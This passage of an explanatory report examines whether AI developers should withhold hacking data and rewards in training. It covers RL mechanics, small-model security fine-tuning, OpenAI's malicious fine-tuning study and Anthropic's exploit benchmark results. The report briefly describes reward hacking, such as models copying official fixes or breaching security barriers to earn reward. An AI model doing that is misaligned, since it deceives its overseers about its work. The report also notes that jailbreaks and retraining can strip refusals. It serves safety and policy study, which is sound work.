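# Should AI developers limit training on hacking, and how do they choose which cyber data and rewards to withhold?

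## What does it mean to train a model to hack, and what can be withheld?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text and computer code one small piece, or token, at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The strongest models can now do part of a security specialist's work. They can read a program, find a flaw in it, and sometimes build an attack on that flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked this ability since 2023. Around 2024, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. In the institute's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access.

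Security skill is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. Some developers teach it on purpose. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models partly on security tasks, using a method described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Other developers hold back. Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The dispute over whether developers should limit such training is mostly about misuse and defence, but it depends on the technical question of what developers can leave out and how much that reduces the model's skill.

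### What hacking consists of

Security work starts with vulnerability discovery, finding a flaw in software that someone could misuse. Turning a known flaw into a working attack is a separate job called exploit development. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both.

Suppose a program that opens picture files has a typical flaw. Each file contains a caption and a number giving the caption's length. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in the listed number of bytes without checking whether they fit. If the listed length is 500 bytes, the program writes 436 bytes past the end of that space, overwriting whatever was stored there. The program usually crashes. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, one of a large family of memory-safety bugs.

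To repair the program, a defender has to work out which line does the copying, who controls the length, whether a stranger's file can reach that line, and whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. A file that triggers the crash is also useful, because the defender can run it again to test the repair. An attacker has to do all of this too, and their work differs only afterwards. The defender adds a length check and is finished, while the attacker studies what is in the overwritten memory and looks for bytes that would make the program do what the attacker wants instead of crashing.

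So the analysis that attackers and defenders share is not inherently offensive or defensive, and developers classify it differently. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* calls making a crash-triggering input a "foundational offensive-security skill". Anthropic regards searching for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, as work that skews towards defenders, since they usually have the code. It considers searching compiled programs, or binaries, the machine instructions that users receive, to be more often the method of an attacker who lacks the source, although it grants that people sometimes have innocent reasons for doing so. For example, a hospital checking a supplier's device may have nothing else to examine.

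*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) divides exploit development into making "exploit primitives" and combining them into a complete attack. A primitive is a small, reliable capability, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of test tasks, gives the model a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. The model must then achieve unauthorised code execution, which means running code with privileges that the program's security rules should have denied. Attackers need this most, but defenders also need it for penetration testing, where a client pays them to break in, and for showing that a flaw is serious.

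A model that can crash a program may still be far from able to exploit it. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026), a Carnegie Mellon professor and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, gave results for 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The models Gemini and Kimi triggered roughly half of the flaws but did not reach code execution on any. The percentages deserve some caution because his figures for another model, GPT-5.5, differ sharply between the talk and an earlier article he wrote.

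Multi-stage intrusion involves more than exploiting a single flaw. The intruder gets into one machine, collects passwords, moves to the next machine, and continues until reaching something worth stealing or breaking. Criminals, state hackers, and penetration testers all do this. Evaluators measure the narrower skills with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles whose solution reveals a secret string that proves success. They test multi-stage intrusion on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network.

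### How training puts a skill into the weights

A training signal is anything that changes a model's weights during training, whether text to predict, demonstrations to imitate, or rewards to earn. All of these work through gradient updates. The training software calculates which direction to move each weight to improve some score, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text and code. Each update raises the probability of the token that came next. Xiaomi trained the larger MiMo-V2.6 model on 30 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, books, academic papers and code. A corpus that broad will contain security advisories and explanations of old flaws unless someone removes them, so a model can learn about hacking even if nobody chose to teach it.

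Post-training covers everything that developers do to the weights after pretraining. (Xiaomi puts a stage it calls mid-training in between, with recordings of AI agents at work.) One part of it is imitation. A developer collects prompts with good responses, and each update makes the good response more probable. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as an average over the examples. For N examples, and apart from a constant factor, that is a sum:

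$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so each example raises the probability of its own response. The formula also applies to pretraining, where x is the text so far and y is the next token.

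In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks without being shown example answers, and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. An RL environment consists of a task, a simulated computer system and an automatic grader. In Xiaomi's security environments, the model receives a real program, in source and compiled form, and a description of a known flaw. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A script then gives a reward only if the program crashed in the right function with the right type of error.

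The update follows the policy gradient, which *One-Token Rollout* (2025) gives in this form (the notation here is slightly condensed):

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

J is the expected reward, τ is one whole attempt, R(τ) is the reward it earned, and a_t is the action the model took at step t after everything in s_t. The formula finds the direction of change in the model's weights that would make these actions more probable, then multiplies it by the reward. The reward applies to every action in the attempt, so if a model breaks a rule while solving a task, the plain formula reinforces the rule-breaking too.

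In practice, developers compare attempts at the same task. Xiaomi's system makes 16 attempts at each task and, in the basic form, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 succeed and earn a reward of 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

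*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular RL algorithms with pass-or-fail rewards amount to raising a rescaled probability of a correct answer. If neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, such algorithms cannot make progress. RL therefore depends on what the model learned in earlier stages of training. Imitation does not have this limit. Wu and colleagues show that it can be read as RL in which only the exact demonstrated response earns a reward, weighted by one divided by the response's current probability, so it pushes hardest on responses that the model would almost never have given. A few demonstrations of an attack technique could thus make it just common enough for later rewards to strengthen, and withholding the demonstrations could keep it too rare.

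### What withholding removes, and what stays

Withholding means leaving a kind of data or reward out of training, so that the model gets no update from it. Let g stand for the direction in which a batch of training moves the weights. Because the gradient is a sum (or an average) over examples, one can split it by subject:

$$g = g_{\text{cyber}} + g_{\text{code}} + g_{\text{other}}$$

Withholding deletes the first term. The others remain, and they may be much larger. In the RL stage of *MiMo-V2.6*, coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and context following 3%. If every training step keeps to that mixture, dropping the security tasks would remove about 1,000 of the 25,000 attempts per step. (The share of attempts is only a rough guide to influence, since some tasks teach more than others.)

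The remaining terms can still teach the deleted subject. After a small step of size η in the direction of the coding term, the expected reward on security tasks is approximately

$$J_{\text{cyber}}(\theta + \eta\, g_{\text{code}}) \approx J_{\text{cyber}}(\theta) + \eta\; g_{\text{code}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{cyber}}(\theta)$$

The dot product at the end is positive when the change that improves coding also improves hacking. It is probably often positive, because an ordinary repair task trains a model to read a large unfamiliar program, run it, and form and test a guess about what went wrong. Those steps make up most of the analysis in the picture-file example. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Only experiments can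 measure the size of the overlap, which may well differ between finding flaws and exploiting them.

### Where a developer can withhold

The earliest point at which developers can withhold material is the training corpus. Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a subject from that corpus, and it is hard to decide where the subject ends. A tutorial on attacking browsers is an easy case, but a manual on how the C language lays out memory is a hard one because attackers and C programmers both need it.

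Developers can also leave security tasks out of the demonstrations. This is harder when the demonstrations come from other models, as many now do. At the end of its training, MiMo-V2.6 learned from several "teacher" models, which scored its output token by token. If a teacher was trained to hack, some of the skill may pass to a student that was never trained in a security environment.

The RL environments are easier to count because somebody has to build or buy each one. Brumley reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 a month. A developer who decides against teaching exploitation can decline to order them.

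Finally, a developer can keep an environment and change its reward. Brumley argues that the grader's check has to match the step the environment is meant to teach, so a crash is enough to show discovery, but showing control takes much stronger evidence, such as making the target start a program it should not be able to start. Developers can also use the choice of check to limit what they train. For example, a grader could reward finding the caption bug and writing a patch that works, but give no reward for taking over the program.

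However, rewards for ordinary coding tasks can also teach a model to hack. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, which need not involve breaking into anything. Xiaomi's team, for example, found its models "repairing" bugs by downloading a newer release of the same software and copying the official fix. But if a model earns the reward by getting past a security barrier, the task trains it to break into systems. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic trained hacking skill by accident.

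How a developer handles such an attempt affects the model's weights. Xiaomi's grader resets the reward of a confirmed cheat to zero. If other attempts in the group succeeded, the cheat scores below the group's average, and the update makes its actions less likely. Xiaomi's software can also mask a passage, which removes it from the loss so that it causes no update. Only masking is withholding in the strict sense, because a zero reward can still train the model against the cheat.

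### Never teaching, removing, refusing and restricting

Withholding is one of several policies that public debate often conflates. A developer who withholds a skill leaves the relevant data and rewards out of training from the start, but the model may still learn the skill from other sources.

Another developer may teach the skill, or let it develop, and then remove it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability the model already has. Gradient routing prepares for removal by sending the weight updates from chosen data to a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later switch off.

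Developers can also leave the skill in place and train the model to refuse. Refusal training adds terms to the sum that raise the probability of declining a request to attack something, but these terms are not aimed at the knowledge itself. A user who finds a prompt that gets round the refusal (a jailbreak) may find the ability intact.

Capability gating means giving different users different levels of a model's ability, through classifiers, verification or separate versions. A classifier here is a second model that screens the conversation and blocks certain requests. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, sends cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to organisations in a restricted programme. The two products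 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and in who can use them. Testers may use yet another version, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that cyber evaluators and some early partners work with reduced safeguards.

Gating works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, so users can remove any gate, and a little retraining may also undo the model's refusals. For such models, only the choices that shape the weights before release last, and users can still try to teach the model a skill the developer withheld.

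Most developers with strong models combine policies. Anthropic, for example, did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but still put classifiers in front of it because the model came close to Mythos 5 in some tests.

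## How much does deliberate training on hacking tasks add?

In published experiments, small open-weight models improved a great deal after training on security tasks, which in one case cost little more than $100. OpenAI gained almost nothing from similar training on a much larger model. The difference is probably due in large part to what each model could already do before training.

### Why cyber tasks suit reinforcement learning

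Reinforcement learning needs a grader that takes little compute and is hard to fool. A short script can often check whether an attack worked, though not whether an essay is good. In a CTF challenge, the script compares the model's answer with the secret string. In Linux privilege escalation, someone with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain the administrator's powers, known as root. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) check for this by putting a random secret in a file that only root can read. A model that produces the secret has almost certainly gained root.

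Crashes are nearly as easy to check. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark CyberGym checks them. The grader runs the model's input on the versions of the program from before and after the official fix. The input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one, so a crash from an unrelated bug doesn't count.

Developers can also adjust the difficulty of these tasks, which Brumley sorts by how hard the target is and how hard the exploit is. A developer can move from a small utility to a browser engine, or stay with one program and ask first for a crash, then for control over some memory, then for code execution.

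This matters because a group of attempts teaches the model something only if the results are mixed. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The training system in *MiMo-V2.6* discards groups of attempts that all get the same result, so a task the model always fails uses computing time without changing the weights. With groups of 16, for example, a model that reaches code execution once in a thousand attempts will produce a group with both successes and failures only 1.6% of the time. If the same model can crash the program once in five attempts, rewarding crashes makes 97% of its groups mixed. This gets learning started, and code execution may later become common enough to reward as well.

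Automatic checks have gaps. Normann and colleagues rewarded only the end result of privilege escalation because they had no reliable way to score the intermediate steps across different kinds of flaw. Every machine in their test was also vulnerable, so the test did not measure the ability to recognise a secure machine and stop, which a real penetration tester needs.

### What small models gain

Training by imitation requires recorded solutions, which are scarce in security because CTF organisers often shut down the target machines after the competition. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating the machines with a language model. The team collected 6,188 write-ups, the explanations that contestants publish afterwards, from 543 competitions. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 acted as the contestant, while another acted as the computer, using the write-up to generate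 plausible output and occasionally give a hint. The team kept simulated sessions that ended with the right secret string and used 9,464 of them to train several open-weight models, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

A follow-up project with the same lead researchers used real software. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 658 challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University and had a language model write the files that set each one up in an isolated container. This can take an expert an hour by hand, but their pipeline averaged half a second per challenge. Two existing models solved 274 of the challenges, and the team trained Qwen3 on 486 of the recorded solutions.

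Both projects tested their models on the same 323 challenges. These are the percentages that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved:

| Test | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InterCode-CTF (91 high-school challenges) | 65.9 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 university challenges) | 4.7 | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Cybench (40 professional challenges) | 5.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
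| All 323 challenges | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |

CTF-Dojo achieved nearly the same gain with about a twentieth as many demonstrations, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost linearly as the team added more. However, the professional test has only 40 challenges, so a rise from 5% to 17.5% means solving seven instead of two. On the university test, the better of the two trained models still succeeded less than one time in six. In mid-2025, the trained models' overall scores came close to the 37.2% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that comparison is now out of date.

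Neither project used reinforcement learning (RL), but Normann and colleagues did when they trained PrivEsc-LLM from a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained the model on 2,000 solutions that a larger model had recorded on automatically generated vulnerable machines. In the RL stage, the small model attacked such machines and received a reward for gaining root access, plus a small bonus for doing so quickly.

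The test had 12 scenarios, each run ten times with a limit of 20 rounds. A round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. The original model reached root in 49 of the 120 runs (40.8%). Imitation raised this to 95 (79.2%), and RL raised it to 112 (93.3%). An untrained Qwen3 model more than three times as large reached root in 51.7% of runs, and Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, did so in 80.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run but took more rounds. With a limit of five rounds, the trained small model was ahead, 78.3% to 66.7%.

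Normann and colleagues estimate that training the final model cost about $121, excluding the trial runs they used to choose among designs. Anyone copying the finished method could skip those runs, so a small group could afford to retrain an open-weight model this way.

### How much of the gain is hacking skill?

Training on hacking tasks also gives a model practice at things that have little to do with hacking, such as issuing commands in the format the test expects. One result in *Cyber-Zero* suggests that this practice can account for a large part of the improvement. The paper reports results for two 7-billion-parameter models, one that other researchers had specialised in repairing software and one general model. Before the security training, the software-repair model solved none of the 323 challenges and the general model solved 10.8%. After training, they solved 16.7% and 16.8% respectively.

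Much of the program-repair model's 16.7-point gain probably came from learning to use the test's tools. The model likely already knew something useful for a high-school security puzzle but could not use the tools. A frontier model that already handles unfamiliar tools well would not get that part of the gain.

Normann and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the instructions. Their untrained model succeeded in 42.1% of runs with detailed instructions and 21.7% with minimal ones, while PrivEsc-LLM stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% with either. PrivEsc-LLM had partly learned how to approach the task without being told. That is useful to an attacker, but a larger model may get the same knowledge from a better prompt.

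The scoring method can also make it harder to tell how much the training adds. Chen and colleagues, most of them at the networking company Cisco, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to draft exploits from entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list that gives each reported flaw a number. Their training set covered more than 4,500 entries. GPT-5.2 graded each draft by comparing it with a known exploit and awarding up to 26 points under eight headings. The grading did not involve running the exploits.

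On flaws that allow remote code execution, the average score rose by more than 42%, from 6.58 to 9.38. The largest part of the increase, 0.87 points, came from avoiding destructive side effects, and another 0.72 came from reproducibility. But targeting accuracy, which covers whether the draft attacks the right flaw in the right way, rose by only 0.26, to 1.03 out of 5. On path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, the total score fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

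Refusals are another reason to be careful with these scores. GPT-5 scored 4.10 on the remote-execution flaws, lower than the 8-billion-parameter model did without fine-tuning. It had refused more than 82% of exploit requests in Chen and colleagues' early tests, so its low score probably reflects refusals more than ability. Their experiment is decent evidence that fine-tuning makes a small model write tidier exploit drafts, but much weaker evidence that it makes the model a better attacker.

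### A larger model that barely improved

OpenAI had reason to measure the effect of hacking training before it released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, because attackers can retrain an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

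For the cyber half of the experiment, the team ran RL on 264 CTF challenges that were rated high-school or university level or had no rating. The model had a terminal and a web browser, but they blocked sites that contained the solutions. The team then tested the model on professional CTF challenges and on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

The score on the professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score, so the gain could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3, a closed model of that period, still scored higher on every test. All the models scored zero on the cyber ranges unless the testers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate solutions from a precursor of o3, and tried several ways of picking the best of many attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage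 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private might accept that many tries, but hundreds of failed tries against a live system would probably attract attention.

They explain that the same method had improved the model's biology scores substantially, partly by removing its refusals, but gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests. Browsing also helped the biology scores, but it contributed something useful to only 4% of the cyber attempts. In most of the remaining failures, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, which are not really security problems. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agent work before release, so a little more practice on security puzzles did not fix these problems.

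OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level for cyber risk. The outside check on this conclusion was limited. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and could propose only changes OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations. METR also objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level.

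I would be wrong to call the result a true worst case, and the study's own list of limitations gives the reasons.

The 264 challenges covered cryptography well but included no zero-days, flaws in real software that its makers do not yet know about. Wallace and colleagues also gave the model fairly simple tools. An attacker with better data might have done better.

Still, a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. CTF-Dojo's demonstrations came from 274 challenges, almost the same number, and they raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by ten points. The tests and training methods differed, and Qwen3 also started with much more to learn about working as an agent than gpt-oss did.

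### Do the gains carry over to unseen tasks?

The teams took care to keep test answers out of the training data. Zhuo and colleagues excluded write-ups from every competition in their tests, and for CTF-Dojo they removed three challenges that overlapped with the tests. Normann and colleagues kept the passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs of their test machines out of training, then scanned every recorded solution for leaks. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to the tests.

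How much more general is another matter, because most of the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. In the PrivEsc-LLM test, ten of the 12 scenarios belonged to families of flaws that the model had practised on. It solved all ten in every run. The team had deliberately withheld one family, in which the attacker misuses access to Docker, a program for running software in containers, to take over the host machine. There PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in two runs out of ten, and all eight of its failures in the whole test came from this scenario. (The last scenario was easy enough that the original model already solved it.)

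In the failed runs, the model found that it had access to Docker and usually gained root inside a container, but could not use this to take control of the host. Gemma 4 solved the same scenario in all ten runs with no special training. Normann and colleagues suggest that their small model had too little pretraining on Docker. This is only one family and ten runs, but it fits the view that RL mostly strengthens abilities a model already partly has.

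Longer RL training made the narrowness worse. Success on the training machines stayed high, but success on new machines fell from 88% to 83% with the plain reward and from 90% to 75% with a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. Models trained with that bonus often tried familiar exploits before looking for any sign that the machine was vulnerable to them.

We can't tell from OpenAI's experiment whether practice on puzzles makes a model better at multi-stage intrusion. The cyber ranges were too hard for the model both before and after training, so a modest improvement would not have shown up in the score.

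### Why a frontier model may respond differently

In the experiments with large gains, the small model learned from a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3 scored 30.3% on the 323 CTF challenges, and the 32-billion-parameter models trained on its sessions scored 31.9% and 33.4%. The write-ups may explain why the smaller models scored slightly higher. PrivEsc-LLM solved 93.3% of the test runs, while its teacher solved 99.2%. These experiments mainly measure how easily a small model can learn a skill from a large one. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy, so it must rely on RL or human experts.

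The tests are also too easy to show improvement in a frontier model. Claude Opus 4.7 already succeeds in every privilege-escalation run, so further training could make it faster but could not raise its score. Measuring any real gain would require harder tasks, such as exploiting a modern browser, and none of these small models was tested on those.

Security training could add more or less to a larger model's hacking ability than to a small one's. A strong model makes fewer basic mistakes for the training to correct, which would make the gain smaller. But it also occasionally succeeds at tasks where a small model always fails, and RL can build on those rare successes. The training budgets also differ. RL for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, which has about a trillion parameters, cost Xiaomi $2.6 million, more than 20,000 times as much as training PrivEsc-LLM.

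*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the Xiaomi model's score on the company's own cyber benchmark rose during that training. But its score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose at the same time, from 58.4 to 72.6, so the cyber gain doesn't show how much the security tasks contributed.

To measure the effect of deliberate training cleanly, a developer would need to train the same frontier model twice, leaving out only the security tasks the second time, and test both versions on difficult, unfamiliar targets. Comparing finished models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Opus, is a rougher substitute. On current evidence, deliberate training adds most when a model has the background knowledge for a kind of attack but little practice carrying it out. It adds little when the model lacks that knowledge or fails because of general weaknesses such as poor planning.

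## How much hacking skill appears when developers leave the training out?

The best evidence comes from the models Anthropic released in 2026, because no two frontier models that differ only in their security training are available to compare. The company says it left deliberate cyber training out of several of them. It says this about Opus 5 in the system card, the report it publishes with each model, and Quartz (2026) reported that it took the same approach with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also attributes any cyber skill in Sonnet 5, a model from its cheaper line, to general ability rather than targeted training.

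The natural comparison is Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model when Opus 5 came out in July. Anthropic may not have deliberately taught Mythos 5 to hack either, and how to interpret the comparison depends largely on whether it did.

### What the five tests measure

Anthropic ran five tests on Opus 5 with its safeguards switched off, so that its classifiers could not lower the scores.

ExploitBench, which Brumley built with the security researcher Seunghyun Lee, covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, with its built-in protections on, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The patch shows where the flaw is, so the test measures whether the model can exploit it. The score counts how many of 16 "capability flags" the model earns. These range from reaching the faulty code and crashing it, through reading and writing memory at will, to running any code the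 attacker chooses.

Anthropic gave each model ten attempts per flaw, for a total of 410 runs per model. In five of the ten, the model received an automatic prompt to keep trying if it stopped early. A "full exploit" in Anthropic's table is a run that ended in arbitrary code execution, so one flaw can count up to ten times for each model.

ExploitGym also starts from known flaws but is broader, with 502 tasks on ordinary programs, 181 on V8 and 186 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic gave the model either two or six hours per task. A second copy of the same model then judged whether each successful attack had used the intended flaw.

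Anthropic developed the Firefox 147 test with Mozilla, which makes the browser. The model gets 50 categories of crash that an older model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It must turn one of them into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. The model makes five attempts starting from each category, for a total of 250 trials. The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox, which confines a web page even after an attacker has taken over the code displaying it. A successful exploit in the test would therefore not be enough to attack a real Firefox user.

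OSS-Fuzz is the only one of the five built to measure whether a model can find software flaws without being told where to look. It is named after a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs, a technique called fuzzing. Anthropic took about 830 entry points, places where a program accepts input, from 228 projects. The model gets an entry point and no hints. A crash scores 0.2, and better control over memory scores more, up to 1.0 for hijacking the program's flow of execution.

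The security company Irregular wrote CyScenarioBench, which tests whole operations. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and include simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the intruder. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

### The scores

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 0 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
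| ExploitBench: average flags out of 16, with reminders | 5.56 | 4.18 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | – | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | – | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | – | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: solve rate | 24.4% | 3.3% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| ExploitGym: order by number of exploits | 3rd | – | 2nd | 1st | – |

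A dash means the text of the Opus 5 system card gives no figure. The last column shows how far Opus 5 closed the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic presents the ExploitGym counts as a bar chart. In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI commentator thezvi reads the chart as showing Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but falling behind with six.

Opus 5 almost matches Mythos 5 at making programs crash but is clearly weaker at turning crashes into attacks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic describes the weakness as a deliberate result of leaving out offensive training.

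The two models' similar scores for finding flaws may partly reflect the limits of the test. Anthropic later ran OSS-Fuzz on Mythos 5.1, which is much better at exploitation than Mythos 5 or Opus 5, and the model crashed 78.7% of the targets. Since three models of different strength all scored 79% or 80%, the remaining targets are probably too hard for all of them or contain no flaws to find. Mythos 5 could therefore be better than Opus 5 at finding bugs without scoring higher on this test.

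The gap in top scores, 4 against 13, is based on only 17 successes. If the two models were equally good and each success were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in twenty.

The Firefox 147 test gives much firmer evidence that Opus 5 is the weaker exploiter. Partial progress in this test means gaining control of a register, one of the processor's small storage slots. Mythos 5 finished 98% of the trials in which it got that far, while Opus 5 finished 60% and Opus 4.8 finished 13%. Anthropic also uses the test to argue that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities, because it made at least partial progress in 218 of the 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 225. That seems wrong to me, since Anthropic supplies the crashes at the start and controlling a register is already a step in exploitation.

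### From 2 exploits to 99

Anthropic says it gave neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 deliberate cyber training, and comparing them doesn't depend on how it trained Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 produced 2 full exploits on ExploitBench, and Opus 5 produced 99. Opus 5 also produced six times as many full exploits on Firefox 147 and crashed twice the share of OSS-Fuzz targets. Anthropic attributes these gains to general improvement, and Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long professional tasks.

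Fifty times as many exploits does not require fifty times the skill. An exploit is a chain of steps, and a failure at any of them spoils the result. If a chain has k steps and the model gets through each with probability r, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{full exploit}) = r^k$$

ExploitBench sorts its flags into five tiers, so we can set k = 5 as an illustration, though the real tiers are not equally hard. Opus 4.8's success rate of 2 in 410 then corresponds to a per-step reliability r of about 0.34, and Opus 5's 99 in 410 to about 0.75. Slightly more than doubling the reliability of each step would therefore be enough to produce the jump. The average number of flags rose from 5.56 to 10.14, which also suggests steadier progress than the count of finished exploits does.

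An attacker cares about the finished exploit, but the arithmetic explains how a broad improvement, such as making fewer mistakes in a long task, can look like a sudden gain in hacking skill. It also explains how Sonnet 5, which had no targeted cyber training either, could average 4.18 flags without ever completing an exploit.

Some of the rise may come from newer training data, since Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026 and the V8 flaws are public. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, the ExploitBench researchers acknowledge that models could draw on their training data, although some of the flaws have no public exploit or bug report. CyScenarioBench is private and its scenarios are new, so published write-ups should help less there. Opus 5's gain on it was fairly small, from 24.4% to 33.7%. That is consistent with newer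 training data explaining some of the rise, but CyScenarioBench also tests a different skill, and its nine challenges are too few to be conclusive.

### Why the cyber ranges give a different ranking

The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens.

The easiest range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says it has 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners completed it in six of ten, and an earlier version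 in three. With only ten attempts each, the difference between eight and six is not meaningful.

Doing Life is a similar network with basic protections such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, but it averaged fewer steps than either Mythos model. Cooling Tower, the hardest range, simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 averaged fewer steps there than Mythos Preview but more than the newer Mythos 5, even though Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained.

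So Mythos 5's lead on Firefox 147 almost disappears on the institute's ranges. One likely reason is that the ranges contain ordinary weaknesses: outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder who finds an administrator's password in a file does not need to corrupt a browser's memory. Once a model can exploit everything a range requires, getting better at exploitation hardly raises its score.

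Persistence and accuracy matter more. In the formula above, a chain of 32 steps succeeds three times in ten when r is about 96.3%, and eight times in ten when r is about 99.3%. These numbers are rough because models can retry failed steps on a real range, but small differences in general reliability have large effects. Opus 5 is about as strong as Mythos 5 at long general tasks, so it should do about as well here.

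That explanation fits poorly with CyScenarioBench, which also consists of multi-stage operations but has Mythos 5 ahead by 47.0% to 33.7%. Perhaps its responsive monitoring and simulated employees make it harder in ways that favour Mythos 5, or perhaps the result is noisy because there are only nine challenges. The institute concludes only that Opus 5 is capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it is already inside. That narrow conclusion is appropriate, since the institute's ranges had no active defenders and nobody acted on the alarms the model set off.

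### Did Anthropic teach Mythos to hack?

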